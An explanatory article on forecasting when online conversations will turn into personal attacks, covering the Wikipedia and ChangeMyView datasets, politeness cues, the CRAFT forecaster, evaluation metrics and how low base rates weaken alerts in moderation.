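# Forecasting when online conversations will turn uncivil, and the risks of acting on the forecast

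## What it means to forecast that a conversation will turn uncivil

Conversational derailment forecasting means estimating, while an online discussion is still civil, how likely it is to end in a personal attack. It is a task in natural language processing (the study of software that works with human language) and is used mainly in content moderation, which keeps a site's discussions within its rules. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task using discussions among Wikipedia editors. Researchers have since built a series of models, called forecasters, that estimate the probability of a future attack from the comments so far. A few of these forecasters have reached real users.

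Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, print the start of a discussion that later led to a personal attack. It comes from a Wikipedia talk page, where editors publicly discuss an article. One editor asks what a passage refers to and proposes dating it from June 2010 to December 2011. A second editor answers that it refers to the Belgian political crisis of 2007 to 2011. The first objects that this combines two crises and asks which reliable sources go back to 2007. The second answers with sarcasm, the first asks for a source again, and the second replies that the first "can not sanely claim" that these must be seen as two crises. The forecasting task is to judge from these comments whether the discussion will end in an insult. Each comment is about dates and sources, and none is openly offensive, but over the course of the exchange one editor keeps pressing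 the same question and the other keeps brushing it off.

### Detection and forecasting

Most moderation software does detection, which means estimating how abusive a posted comment is. Forecasting concerns a comment that nobody has written yet. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) describe the practical difference as one of timing, since a forecast can reach a moderator before the discussion gets out of control. On the Belgian thread, a properly working detector has nothing to flag for six comments.

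Forecasts are also harder to check. A moderator who doubts a detector can read the comment and overrule it, but one who doubts a forecast has to let the conversation continue to find out. If the moderator intervenes and the thread stays civil, perhaps the intervention worked, or perhaps no attack was coming. Forecasts are wrong more often, too. Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* that predicting the future is inherently harder than detecting something that has already happened.

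### Derailment, risk score, threshold, alert

Here, a conversation derails when it starts civilly but one participant later personally attacks another. Sharp disagreement alone doesn't count. For the Wikipedia data, crowdworkers read the conversations and judged whether they contained an attack. For data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum, researchers treat a conversation as derailed if a moderator removed a comment under the forum's Rule 2, which forbids rudeness and hostility. A forecaster trained on ChangeMyView therefore learns to predict these removals, which don't include attacks the moderators overlooked.

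Papers differ in what they call derailment. *Toxicity Ahead* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, 2025), a study of GitHub, where programmers host and discuss code, uses "derailment point" for an earlier moment, when the conversation has soured but nobody has yet posted anything toxic. Annotators found no such moment in 34 of 198 toxic threads, or roughly one in six. If careful readers couldn't find a warning in those threads afterwards, it's hard to see how a forecaster reading the same text could. The researchers left these threads out of their analysis, so their performance figures don't cover them.

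After each comment, a forecaster outputs a risk score. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, write this as a conditional probability, which in simplified notation is

*r*(*t*) = P(attack later in the conversation | comments 1 to *t*).

The score *r*(*t*) lies between 0 and 1. Developers fix a threshold *T*, and the system raises an alert, also called a trigger, the first time *r*(*t*) exceeds *T*. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Tran and colleagues pick the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on a separate set of conversations. Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built ConvoWizard, a browser extension that warns ChangeMyView users when the score exceeds 0.55 (*Thread With Caution*, 2022).

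Suppose the scores over five comments are 0.20, 0.35, 0.61, 0.40 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.55, the alert comes after the third comment and stays in place even though the score later falls.

### Scoring a whole conversation

Researchers test a forecaster on finished conversations whose outcomes they know. They give it the comments one at a time, withhold the last one (the attack itself, if the conversation derails), and score each conversation once. An alert counts as a hit if an attack follows and as a false positive if the conversation stays civil. If the forecaster gives no alert, that counts as a miss when an attack follows and as correct otherwise.

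The invented counts below show the same forecaster on a test set where half the conversations derail and on a live forum where one in a hundred does.

| | Test set | Live forum |
|---|---|---|
| Derailing conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Alert before the attack (hit) | 75 | 75 |
| No alert (miss) | 25 | 25 |
| Civil conversations | 100 | 9,900 |
| Alert (false positive) | 35 | 3,465 |
| No alert (correct) | 65 | 6,435 |
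| **Base rate** | 50% | 1% |
| **Recall** | 75% | 75% |
| **False positive rate** | 35% | 35% |
| **Precision** | 68% | 2% |

Recall is the share of derailing conversations for which an alert comes before the attack, here 75 of 100. The false positive rate is the share of civil conversations that trigger an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are followed by an attack, which is 75 of 110 on the test set but only 75 of 3,540 on the forum. The forecaster is no worse on the forum, but its precision is lower because the base rate, the share of all watched conversations that derail, is lower there.

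Papers also report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Accuracy works well enough on an evenly split test set, but it would be nearly useless on the invented forum, because a program that never raised an alert would score 99%.

The error rates in the table are close to those of the most accurate model in Tran and colleagues' ChangeMyView benchmark, which had a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 34%. The base rate of one in a hundred is more of a guess. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly one percent of Wikipedia comments are antisocial, and Nextdoor (2022), a social network for neighborhoods, said that 0.34% of its content was reported as harmful in 2021. Both figures are for single comments or posts, and the rate per conversation could be quite different.

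The false positive rate may also differ on a live forum. Test sets pair each derailing conversation with a civil one from the same talk page or under the same post, so the civil conversations lean toward contentious subjects, and ordinary threads might set off fewer alerts. But for even half the alerts on the invented forum to be right, with recall unchanged, the false positive rate would need to drop from 35% to below 0.8%. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge that a live system would need a stricter threshold, and they leave open whether the resulting loss of recall would be acceptable.

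Horizon is the number of comments between the alert and the attack, which researchers average over the attacks that a system correctly forecasts. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil report an average of about three comments on Wikipedia and four on ChangeMyView. A longer horizon is not always better, because a system can achieve it by raising alerts on little evidence. Among the 13 models that Tran and colleagues compared, the one with the longest average horizon (4.7 comments) also had the highest false positive rate (55.5%).

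One problem with this scoring rule is that a single score above the threshold is enough to forecast incivility, so only the highest score in a conversation matters, and every further comment is another chance to exceed the threshold. Yuan and colleagues object that one unusually high score at the second comment makes a civil conversation a false positive, however low the later scores are. They also grade forecasters on the average score across the conversation, which is 0.37 in the five-comment example. This is a fairer test of consistency, but the full average is available only once the conversation is over, so it is useful for ranking forecasters but not for deciding when a moderator should act.

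Tran and colleagues keep the usual rule and add a measure called forecast recovery. To calculate it, they take the conversations where the model raised an alert but the score ended at or below the threshold. They subtract the number that ended in an attack from the number that stayed civil, then divide by the size of the test set. A positive value means that the model was right more often than wrong when it changed its forecast.

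### The unknown horizon

A live conversation doesn't come with a length. It may stop after the next comment, run for another thirty, or erupt at any point along the way. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil call this the unknown horizon. (The horizon metric is a different thing, which researchers can compute only after an attack has happened.)

Earlier studies of conversational outcomes mostly avoided the problem. Some used the whole conversation up to the event, which requires knowing when the event will happen. Others used a fixed window, often the opening comments. In the Belgian thread, a two-comment window contains a question and an answer but misses the repeated questioning that starts at comment three. A longer window would include it, but in some other thread the attack will come before the window ends.

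After every comment, the system has to choose whether to act or wait. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) describes the risks of each choice. An early alert is based on very little text and may well be a false alarm. Waiting provides more evidence if the conversation continues, but the next comment may be the attack, and then it is too late to prevent it. Nearly all forecasters make this choice with a fixed threshold, which ignores where the conversation might go next.

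Elapsed time doesn't help much in deciding when to stop watching a quiet thread, and how long a system should wait seems to depend on the site. Of the 159 derailing GitHub threads that Imran and colleagues analyzed, 73 had their first toxic comment within eight hours of the first sign of trouble, while 40 had it more than seven days after. On Wikipedia, one administrator told Schluger and colleagues that a discussion with no new comment for two or three days is probably over.

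### Reactive, pre-screening and proactive moderation

The value of an early warning depends on what a moderator could do with it. Schluger and colleagues sort moderation by when it happens relative to the offense.

In reactive moderation, the most common kind, moderators act after someone has posted a comment that breaks a rule. They remove the comment, hide it, or suspend its author. The one real advantage is that they can point to an actual offense. By then, though, people have read the attack and the discussion has been derailed. Moderators also have to read the worst comments, and some face retaliation from the users they punish.

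Pre-screening holds every comment until a moderator approves it. The *New York Times* does this, and in 2022, even with algorithmic help, it took comments on its top stories for only eight hours a day on weekdays. The delay rules out real-time conversation, and critics see pre-screening as a threat to free speech. Moderators still have to read every attack, so the method protects only the audience.

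Proactive moderation tries to keep a conversation civil before anyone has broken a rule. Platforms can do this through design, such as displaying the rules or limiting how often people can post. Moderators can also join a tense discussion and steer it back to its topic, but this takes a lot of time and scales badly. A forecaster could help by picking out the threads to watch. Proactive moderation also raises worries about censorship, because nobody has done anything wrong yet. Schluger and colleagues reply that reactive moderation does harm as well, so sticking with it is "not a neutral ethical choice". This is a good reason to study the alternatives, but it doesn't settle how far a moderator may go on the strength of a forecast.

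*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes workshops with 33 moderation professionals, many of whom complained that the industry still concentrates on reacting. One said companies tend to use "proactive" to mean "getting rid of something before it's reported", which in this report's terms is still reactive moderation, only faster. Another participant, who favored prevention, said there is "no way to predict a violation before it happens" and preferred friction, such as a prompt asking users whether they really want to send a message. A risk score gives only the probability of a violation, so this objection applies mainly when someone treats the score as more than a probability.

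### Who would use a forecast, and how it could go wrong

Moderators are the obvious users of a forecaster, which could give them a list of threads to watch. A false positive would waste a few minutes of their time. Participants could use one too, as with ConvoWizard, which warns people about to reply that the conversation looks tense. A platform can also act on a forecast itself. In May 2022, Nextdoor began rolling out a pop-up reminder to its US users, with tips for a more empathetic discussion. It appears before someone comments if the company's model, which uses the full conversation, predicts that the thread will become heated.

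A civil conversation can usually continue after a needless intervention, although Kim and colleagues warn that the intervention may disrupt legitimate disagreement or suppress minority views. Much more is at stake when someone closes a conversation or blames a participant because of a prediction alone, two misuses that Schluger and colleagues name.

Closing a thread prevents anyone from learning whether the forecast was right. On the invented forum, closing every thread at the first alert would shut down 3,465 civil discussions to stop 75 attacks. A risk score also gives no grounds for blaming a participant, because it is a probability about the conversation as a whole. A high score after the sixth comment of the Belgian thread would not show which of the two editors was about to lose their temper or which had provoked it.

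## Predicting personal attacks on Wikipedia from the first two comments

Zhang and colleagues introduced the forecasting task in 2018 in a narrow form. Their program gets the first comment and first reply from each of two discussions on the same Wikipedia talk page. All four comments are civil, and the program has to pick the discussion that will end in a personal attack. It picks correctly a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

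### Building the pairs

The researchers, who worked at Cornell University, the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw (a technology unit of Google), reconstructed about 50 million conversations from the edit history of English Wikipedia. Because a random sample would have contained very few attacks, they first searched for candidates with Jigsaw's Perspective API, a classifier that scores the toxicity of a comment from 0 to 1. A conversation became a candidate for the derailing group if some comment after the first two scored at least 0.6 and every comment before it scored below 0.4. In candidates for the civil group, every comment scored below 0.4. The attacker also had to be one of the two editors in the opening exchange, because the researchers wanted to study collaborators who turn on each other, not vandals who join later.

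Three crowdworkers then read each candidate conversation and decided whether its last comment was a personal attack on someone else in the discussion. Zhang and colleagues kept a conversation only if all three saw an attack, which left 435 of the 3,218 candidates. A majority vote would have let in ambiguous cases, such as a remark that editors must document things "however ridiculous we find them", which could be an insult or a statement of policy.

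Annotators in a further crowdsourcing job checked that the conversations had started civilly. This check was more lenient, because a conversation failed only if at least three annotators found a toxic comment in it. An opening that two annotators thought rude could still pass, so some of the early signs in the study may be mild rudeness already present in the opening comments.

Discussions of politics and religion attract more attacks than most, so a program could do well just by recognizing those subjects. To prevent that, Zhang and colleagues paired conversations from the same talk page, choosing the match closest in time if there were several. They ended up with 1,270 conversations, or 635 pairs, from 582 talk pages. The conversations averaged 4.6 comments, so most attacks came soon after the opening.

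The dataset leaves out any attack that Perspective failed to detect, and the researchers warn that these may be the subtler ones. Perspective will soon be unavailable for repeating the search on new conversations, since Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

### Politeness strategies and prompt types

The paper's main example comes from the talk page about the Dyatlov Pass incident, in which nine hikers died in the Ural Mountains in 1959. One editor asks why the article doesn't mention an altercation with a foreign intelligence group, and concedes that the source is weak but says this "doesn't mean that it doesn't exist". Another editor asks in reply whether they should put a bad source in the article because it exists.

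In a separate discussion on the same page, an editor asks whether a newspaper counts as a reliable source. The editor says the article seems to rely on just one of its stories, which speculates about missile launches and UFOs. The editor offers to look for other sources and "maybe do a rewrite". Another editor replies that the newspaper is presumably as reliable as any other mainstream outlet.

One of these discussions ended with an editor telling another "you're coming off as a total d\*\*k". Zhang and colleagues don't state which, but their commentary leaves little doubt that it was the one about the intelligence group. Both discussions open with a question and concern a weak source, but they differ in tone. The question about the intelligence group is a challenge, and the reply is another question rather than an answer. The editor worried about the newspaper softens the criticism with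 "it seems" and "I don't think", and gets an answer.

The researchers gave the program two kinds of cue to capture such differences. The first, politeness strategies, comes from linguistics. Some strategies, such as greetings, thanks and "please", build rapport, while others, such as hedges, make a statement or request less of an imposition. The list also includes markers of bluntness, such as direct questions and sentences that start with "you" or "your". The program finds these markers by matching patterns in the grammar of each sentence. It checks for 19 markers in each of the two comments, which gives 38 features.

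Prompt types describe a comment's role in the conversation. The method infers them from replies rather than from a list written in advance, on the theory that comments that draw similar replies have similar roles. In an example from slides by Zhang and colleagues, "Let me know if you agree with this" and "I have been working on creating a new section" share almost no words, but the method groups them together because people answer both with remarks like "OK, I'll take a look later".

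The calculation starts with a table *R* that marks which recurring phrasings occur in which replies. Singular value decomposition, a way of compressing a large table into a few dimensions, approximates it as

*R* ≈ *U S V*ᵀ.

Each row of *U* gives one phrasing a position according to the replies in which it occurs. A second table, *P*, records the replies that each phrasing drew when it appeared in the comment before. Calculating

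*P̂* = *P V S*⁻¹

gives each phrasing another position in the same space, this time according to the replies it draws. Phrasings that draw similar replies end up close together, and a clustering algorithm divides them into groups. A new comment takes the average position of its phrasings and joins the nearest group.

The researchers ran this method on a separate set of talk page conversations and settled on six types of comment, which they named factual check, moderation (rebukes and disputes over blocks or reverted edits), coordination, casual remark, action statement (requests and explanations about edits) and opinion. The names are the researchers' interpretations of the clusters. Each of the first two comments has one feature per type, which adds 12 features.

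### Which cues go with an attack

The first comments in conversations that later derailed were significantly more likely to contain direct questions, sentences starting with "you", or factual checks, which often dispute what the article says. Civil conversations more often began with greetings, thanks, hedges, or a coordination or opinion prompt. Replies in conversations that derailed also used more second-person pronouns, while replies in civil ones had more sentences starting with "I" or "we".

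Some of these findings are less certain than others, because testing dozens of cues will turn up a few that look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, direct questions, an opening "you" and greetings remained significant, but thanks, factual checks, opinion prompts and one measure of hedging did not.

On GitHub, Imran and colleagues also found 16.8% more second-person address and 13.2% more questioning in comments at the point where a thread began to deteriorate than in ordinary comments. However, annotators had chosen those comments because they already seemed to signal trouble, so the selection may account for some of the difference. In *Conversational receptiveness* (2020), Yeomans, Minson and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors whose posts showed more willingness to engage with opposing views were less likely to receive personal attacks.

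### How well the cues predict

Zhang and colleagues used the features in a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each feature a weight, and tested it on talk pages that were not in the training data.

| Information used | Features | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 50% |
| Participants' experience and anonymity | 5 | 51.2% |
| Positive and negative words | 4 | 55.4% |
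| All individual words | 5,000 | 56.7% |
| Prompt types | 12 | 59.2% |
| Politeness strategies | 38 | 60.5% |
| Toxicity scores | 2 | 60.5% |
| Politeness strategies and prompt types | 50 | 61.6% |
| The same, with toxicity scores | 52 | 64.9% |
| Human readers | | 72% |

Using politeness and prompt types alone, the model is right on 61.6% of the 635 pairs, or about 391, which is 74 more than guessing would give. Adding the toxicity scores gives about 21 more right answers. The researchers note that those scores have an unfair advantage, because Perspective was trained on labeled Wikipedia comments and had also been used to pick the conversations for the dataset. In their talk, they compared the human 72% with the 65% that includes toxicity scores, but the figure to compare for politeness and prompt types alone is 61.6%.

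The human accuracy figure is rough because it comes from only 100 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The pairs came from an early batch that the researchers had checked by hand, and the majority vote of three volunteers decided each answer. The model using politeness and prompt types was right on 80% of the pairs that people got right, so it probably uses some of the same cues.

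People still chose wrongly in more than a quarter of the pairs. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed the mistakes, they found discussions that had seemed likely to end in an attack but remained civil because someone stayed calm or made amends. Presumably even the most careful reader could not have predicted this from the first two comments.

The cues were no less predictive when the attack came later in the conversation. In the 282 pairs where it came after the fourth comment, the model using politeness and prompt types was correct 67.4% of the time, while the models using individual words or sentiment did no better than chance. The improvement over the 61.6% accuracy for all pairs could be noise in a smaller sample.

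Choosing which of two paired conversations will derail is an artificial task. It tests whether the model tends to rank the derailing conversation above its civil partner, which requires no threshold. A moderator has to judge each thread alone, without knowing that exactly one of two will derail. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil later tested the 2018 cues on individual conversations, using an enlarged set of 4,188 from Wikipedia. Accuracy was 58.9%, with a recall of 57.6% and a false positive rate of 39.8%. On ChangeMyView, accuracy was only 54.4%. CRAFT, their own forecaster, which updates its risk score after every comment, reached 66.5% accuracy on the Wikipedia set.

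Cues about a comment's purpose still improve forecasts, but only modestly. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to label training comments with speech acts, such as disagreeing or criticizing, and trained a forecaster to recognize them. On the enlarged Wikipedia set, this raised the F1 score (averaged over the two outcomes and several training set sizes) from 61.0 to 62.5. The labels helped most when training data were scarce. With nearly 12,000 training conversations from ChangeMyView, a model trained on text alone did slightly better than one trained with the labels.

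### Experience and anonymity

Zhang and colleagues predicted personal attacks with only 51.2% accuracy, which is indistinguishable from guessing, when they used five features describing how many edits the participants had made and whether they were anonymous. One might have expected these features to help, because newcomers and anonymous editors seem likely to cause more of the trouble.

Across Wikipedia as a whole, however, anonymity is associated with attacks. *Ex Machina* (2016), a study of Wikipedia comments, estimated that 3.1% of anonymous users' comments in 2015 were attacks, compared with 0.5% of registered users' comments. The two results may well be compatible. The 2018 dataset includes only attackers who had first taken part in a civil exchange, so it excludes people who just post an insult and leave. Pairing by talk page also removes any difference between pages with many anonymous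 editors and pages with few.

Experienced editors attack people too. In the 2015 data, users who had written more than 100 comments that year made 30% of the attacks. Edit counts and anonymity are crude measures, though, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether a user's earlier blocks or attacks would be better predictors.

### Future attackers and their partners

To test whether the warning signs come only from the person who later attacks, Zhang and colleagues split the data by who wrote the first comment. The future attacker wrote it in 304 of the pairs, and the partner wrote it in the other 331.

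When the future attacker wrote first, both editors tended to be blunt. The partner's reply was especially likely to contain second-person pronouns, which the researchers interpret as pushing back and perhaps even escalating. Anyone who wants to assign fault from a forecast could therefore easily blame the wrong person by counting blunt phrases. The partner's "you" may be a reasonable response to a hostile question, or it may make things worse, and a reader can't tell which from the counts.

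When the future attacker's partner wrote first, the opening comment looked much like those in civil conversations, and the signs of an attack grew stronger once the attacker replied. This fits the common assumption that attackers bring most of the hostility. But these partners still started sentences with "you" more often than editors who opened civil conversations, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of a partner's wording may be an early sign of the attack.

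### Correlation and cause

Both conversations in a pair come from the same talk page, so the differences in wording can't simply reflect that some articles are more contentious than others. But two discussions on one page can still differ in how much is at stake, and the participants in one may have quarreled before. An editor who has just had work deleted may both ask blunt questions and be more likely to end up in a fight, in which case rewording the questions wouldn't prevent the attack.

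Editors also choose which discussions to join. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020) illustrates the resulting bias with agents who help clients. If agents select their own conversations, a good record may only mean that they picked easier clients. Assigning conversations at random would remove the bias, but Wikipedia doesn't assign them. Zhang and colleagues call their analysis correlational and suggest randomized experiments.

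*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* describes later, pre-registered experiments on a related style of writing, with American partisans who disagreed about politics. Training one person to use receptive language, which includes hedging and acknowledging the other side, led the opponent to use more of it. Even a single receptive message improved how people rated each other. This is evidence that wording can change how a disagreement goes, but not that hedging alone has much effect, because the scoring model gives phrases of agreement and acknowledgment roughly six times the weight of hedges. The experiments measured language and ratings, not personal attacks, so they don't show whether writing "it seems" instead of "you" would make a personal attack on Wikipedia less likely.

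## CRAFT, a forecast updated after every comment

The 2018 politeness cues come from the first two comments of a discussion, so they give one forecast that is never updated. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built CRAFT (Conversational Recurrent Architecture for ForecasTing) to update the risk score after every comment. On Wikipedia test conversations, it predicted about three in four attacks, but it also raised an alert in 44% of the conversations that stayed civil. CRAFT later supplied the risk scores for two tools, ConvoWizard and a prototype for Wikipedia administrators.

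### Two encoders

Conversations vary in length, but a simple statistical model needs a fixed number of inputs. A recurrent neural network avoids this problem by reading a sequence one item at a time and using each item to update a running summary, which is stored as a vector (a list of numbers). CRAFT uses two of these networks, with the output of one feeding into the other.

The first, the utterance encoder, processes a single comment token by token (a token is roughly a word or punctuation mark):

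*h*(*m*) = *f*₁(*h*(*m* − 1), *w*(*m*)).

Here *w*(*m*) is the comment's *m*-th token and *h*(*m*) is the summary after that token. The network learns the function *f*₁ during training. In CRAFT, *f*₁ is a gated recurrent unit, a common design in which learned gates control how much of the old summary carries over. The summary after the last token represents the whole comment, and is written *v*(*n*) for the *n*-th comment of a conversation.

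The second network, the context encoder, does the same with whole comments in place of tokens:

*k*(*n*) = *f*₂(*k*(*n* − 1), *v*(*n*)).

The vector *k*(*n*) depends on every comment so far and on their order, and updating it for a new comment takes only one more step. In the Belgian thread, *v*(5) represents a request for a source, which alone gives a forecaster little evidence. The vector *k*(5) can also carry information about the same request in comment 3 and the sarcastic answer in comment 4.

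A small classifier with three layers, *g*, then turns the context vector into a risk score:

*r*(*n*) = σ(*g*(*k*(*n*))),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil interpret the result as the probability that the next comment will be the attack.

### Learning to reply before learning to forecast

Networks like these need a lot of training data, but only a few thousand conversations were labeled as derailing or not. The researchers adopted a method used for chatbots, training the network to produce the next comment in a conversation from the ones before it. This requires no labels, so they could use unlabeled conversations, which are plentiful.

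In this first stage, pre-training, a third network called the decoder starts from the context vector, so that *d*(0) = *k*(*n*), and generates a reply one token at a time:

*d*(*t*) = *f*₃(*d*(*t* − 1), *w*(*t* − 1)), *w*(*t*) = *f*₄(*d*(*t*)).

The first equation updates the decoder's summary using the previous token of the reply. In the second, *f*₄ gives each word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The researchers pre-trained on a million Wikipedia conversations and, separately, on over 600,000 from ChangeMyView. The idea is that a summary good enough for predicting the reply should also contain clues about where the conversation is heading. The 2018 prompt types were based on a similar idea, since they grouped comments by the replies they drew.

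In the second stage, fine-tuning, a classifier replaces the decoder and the network trains on labeled conversations. If the attack is comment 7, the network receives comments 1 to 6 and the correct answer is 1. For a civil conversation, it receives everything except the last comment and the correct answer is 0. The penalty for a score *r*, called cross-entropy, is −log *r* before an attack and −log(1 − *r*) in a civil conversation. Just before an attack, a score of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22, while a score of 0.2 gives 1.61. Training adjusts the encoders as well as the classifier, so the summaries become more useful for forecasting.

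When Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil skipped pre-training and trained CRAFT only on the labeled conversations, its forecasts were no better than random guesses.

CRAFT trains only on the moment before the final comment, but a live system needs a score after every comment. Kim and colleagues argue that such training biases forecasters toward detecting immediate tension, although it worked better than training on partial conversations in an earlier comparison. Tran and colleagues suggest that the model is rarely trained on tense moments that pass, because when a conversation turns tense and then recovers, the training snapshot comes after the recovery. The model may therefore overestimate the risk at such moments. Consistent with this, the best threshold for six later models trained the same way was above 0.5 in 28 of 30 training runs, with an average of 0.65. ConvoWizard uses a threshold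 of 0.55, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the original CRAFT paper.

The score is literally a forecast of whether the next comment will be an attack, but the scoring rule also counts an alert as a hit if the attack comes later. For example, an alert three comments before an attack counts as a hit.

### The Wikipedia and ChangeMyView datasets

Most conversations in the 2018 Wikipedia dataset were short. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil repeated the annotation procedure on longer ones, with at least four comments before the attack, and enlarged the set to 4,188 conversations. They capped the length at ten comments to avoid overwhelming the crowdworkers. As before, each derailing conversation is paired with a civil one from the same talk page, now of similar length, and annotators checked that the comments before each attack were civil.

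The researchers worried that such strict labels might not match what moderators care about, so they built a second dataset from ChangeMyView. It contains 6,842 conversations, half of which ended with a comment that a moderator removed for rudeness or hostility. Whoever wrote the removed comment had already taken part in the conversation. Each of these conversations is paired with a civil one under the same original post. The data excludes the post itself, so CRAFT has to make its forecast without the opinion that started the argument.

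Nobody checked the earlier comments on ChangeMyView for civility. Some may be hostile remarks that moderators missed, so some of CRAFT's apparent forecasts may be detections of attacks that had already happened. The researchers therefore treat Wikipedia as their main test and advise taking the ChangeMyView analyses with "an additional grain of salt".

Tran and colleagues report that both datasets were split into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. That leaves about 840 test conversations from Wikipedia and 1,370 from ChangeMyView.

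### How accurate it is

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil compared CRAFT with simpler forecasters. Two used only the first two comments, and two updated their forecasts as the conversation went on. They also tested a version of CRAFT that has no context encoder and so scores each new comment without using the earlier ones. All figures in the table are percentages, and FPR stands for false positive rate.

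| Forecaster | Wikipedia accuracy | Wikipedia recall | Wikipedia FPR | ChangeMyView accuracy | ChangeMyView recall | ChangeMyView FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, first two comments | 56.5 | 65.5 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 57.0 |
| 2018 cues, first two comments | 58.9 | 57.6 | 39.8 | 54.4 | 48.3 | 39.5 |
| Words, all comments so far | 60.6 | 79.3 | 58.1 | 59.9 | 65.9 | 46.2 |
| 2018 cues, latest two comments | 60.6 | 62.4 | 41.2 | 56.8 | 58.2 | 44.6 |
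| CRAFT without context encoder | 64.9 | 66.7 | 36.9 | 57.7 | 71.2 | 55.7 |
| CRAFT | **66.5** | 77.1 | 44.1 | **63.4** | 77.5 | 50.7 |

CRAFT has the highest accuracy on both sites. On Wikipedia, a simpler method that counts the words in all comments so far catches slightly more attacks, but it raises false alarms in 58% of civil conversations.

The evidence for the context encoder is stronger on ChangeMyView than on Wikipedia. The encoder adds 5.7 percentage points of accuracy on ChangeMyView, or about 78 more test conversations forecast correctly, but only 1.6 points on Wikipedia, or about 13 conversations. Part of the higher recall on Wikipedia comes from raising more alerts, both correct and false.

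Schluger and colleagues, who used CRAFT in the prototype for administrators, note that its F1 score of 69.8% on Wikipedia is close to that of some models in ORES, a moderation tool already popular there. But the data is evenly split, so a program that raised an alert in every conversation would have 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 66.7%. CRAFT beats that by about three points on Wikipedia and one on ChangeMyView. Accuracy better shows what the model has learned, because the same program would score only 50%.

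Chance may also have slightly inflated the published figures. Tran and colleagues retrained CRAFT five times with different random starting points and averaged the results. On Wikipedia, accuracy was 64.8%, with a recall of 70.1% and a false positive rate of 40.5%. On the original ChangeMyView set, accuracy was 61.8%. CRAFT had the highest false positive rate of the 13 models in their larger ChangeMyView benchmark.

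### How much warning it gives

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found that CRAFT gave an average warning of three comments on Wikipedia and four on ChangeMyView. Of the Wikipedia attacks it correctly forecast, more than half came at least three hours after the alert, and 39% at least 12 hours after. About 30% of all Wikipedia attacks in the test, including those CRAFT missed, came with at least 12 hours' warning.

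Whether that is enough warning depends on how quickly moderators respond. On ChangeMyView, CRAFT gave at least two hours' warning for just over half of the attacks it correctly forecast. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) found that about 40% of the comments moderators removed there had been up for more than two hours. Moderators working at that speed would reach many of the flagged threads too late, unless they responded faster to alerts than to user reports.

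### Does the order of comments matter?

A blunt comment followed by a polite one suggests something different from the same two comments in reverse. CRAFT can in principle represent this difference, but the features a neural network uses aren't directly visible, so Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil ran two shuffling experiments to test whether comment order affects CRAFT's forecasts.

In the first, they took conversations in which CRAFT had raised an alert and shuffled the comments before the one that triggered it, leaving that comment in place. The alert disappeared in roughly a fifth of cases on Wikipedia and 12% on ChangeMyView. A model that only counted words would have given the same forecast whatever the order.

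This shows that CRAFT is sensitive to order, but perhaps not that it has learned much about it. Scrambled conversations are often incoherent, with answers coming before questions, and CRAFT's training data contained nothing like them. Some of the original scores must also have been barely above the threshold, where almost any change could cancel the alert. About four in five alerts on Wikipedia remained after the shuffling.

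The second experiment is more informative because the researchers retrained the model. They shuffled the comments within every conversation, including those used for pre-training, so the scrambled test conversations resembled the training data. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65% on Wikipedia and from 63.4% to 59.5% on ChangeMyView. Comment order therefore helps, especially on ChangeMyView, but most of CRAFT's advantage over guessing comes from what the comments say.

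### What an alert means when derailment is rare

Half of the test conversations derailed, which is far more than on any normal site. Bayes' formula gives the precision at other base rates. If *b* is the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

P(derails | alert) = *R b* / (*R b* + *F* (1 − *b*)).

The numerator is the share of all conversations that derail and set off an alert in time. The denominator adds the share that stay civil but set off an alert. The table applies CRAFT's Wikipedia rates, *R* = 0.771 and *F* = 0.441, to 10,000 conversations. The base rates of 1% and 5% are illustrative.

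| Base rate | Conversations that derail | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the test) | 5,000 | 3,855 | 2,205 | 63.6% |
| 5% | 500 | 386 | 4,190 | 8.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 77 | 4,366 | 1.7% |

If 1% of conversations led to an attack, 10,000 conversations would include 100 attacks. CRAFT would flag 4,443 of those conversations, and only one alert in 58 would be correct. A moderator who spent two minutes on each flagged conversation would need 148 hours to check them all. CRAFT would also miss 23 of the 100 attacks.

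The alerts still carry some information. At the same base rate, a conversation with an alert is about four times as likely to derail as one without, which has a 0.4% chance. Alerts could help a moderator decide which threads to read first, but an alert is very weak evidence that any particular thread will derail.

The risk scores need a similar correction. CRAFT learned from data in which half the conversations derailed, so a score of 0.55 doesn't mean a 55% chance of an attack on a live site. If the scores were accurate probabilities on the evenly split data, multiplying a score's odds, *r* / (1 − *r*), by *b* / (1 − *b*) would give the odds at a new base rate *b*. At a base rate of 1%, a score of 0.55 would then correspond to a probability of about 1.2%, and a score of 0.95 to only 16%. Showing users or moderators the raw score as a percentage would badly mislead them.

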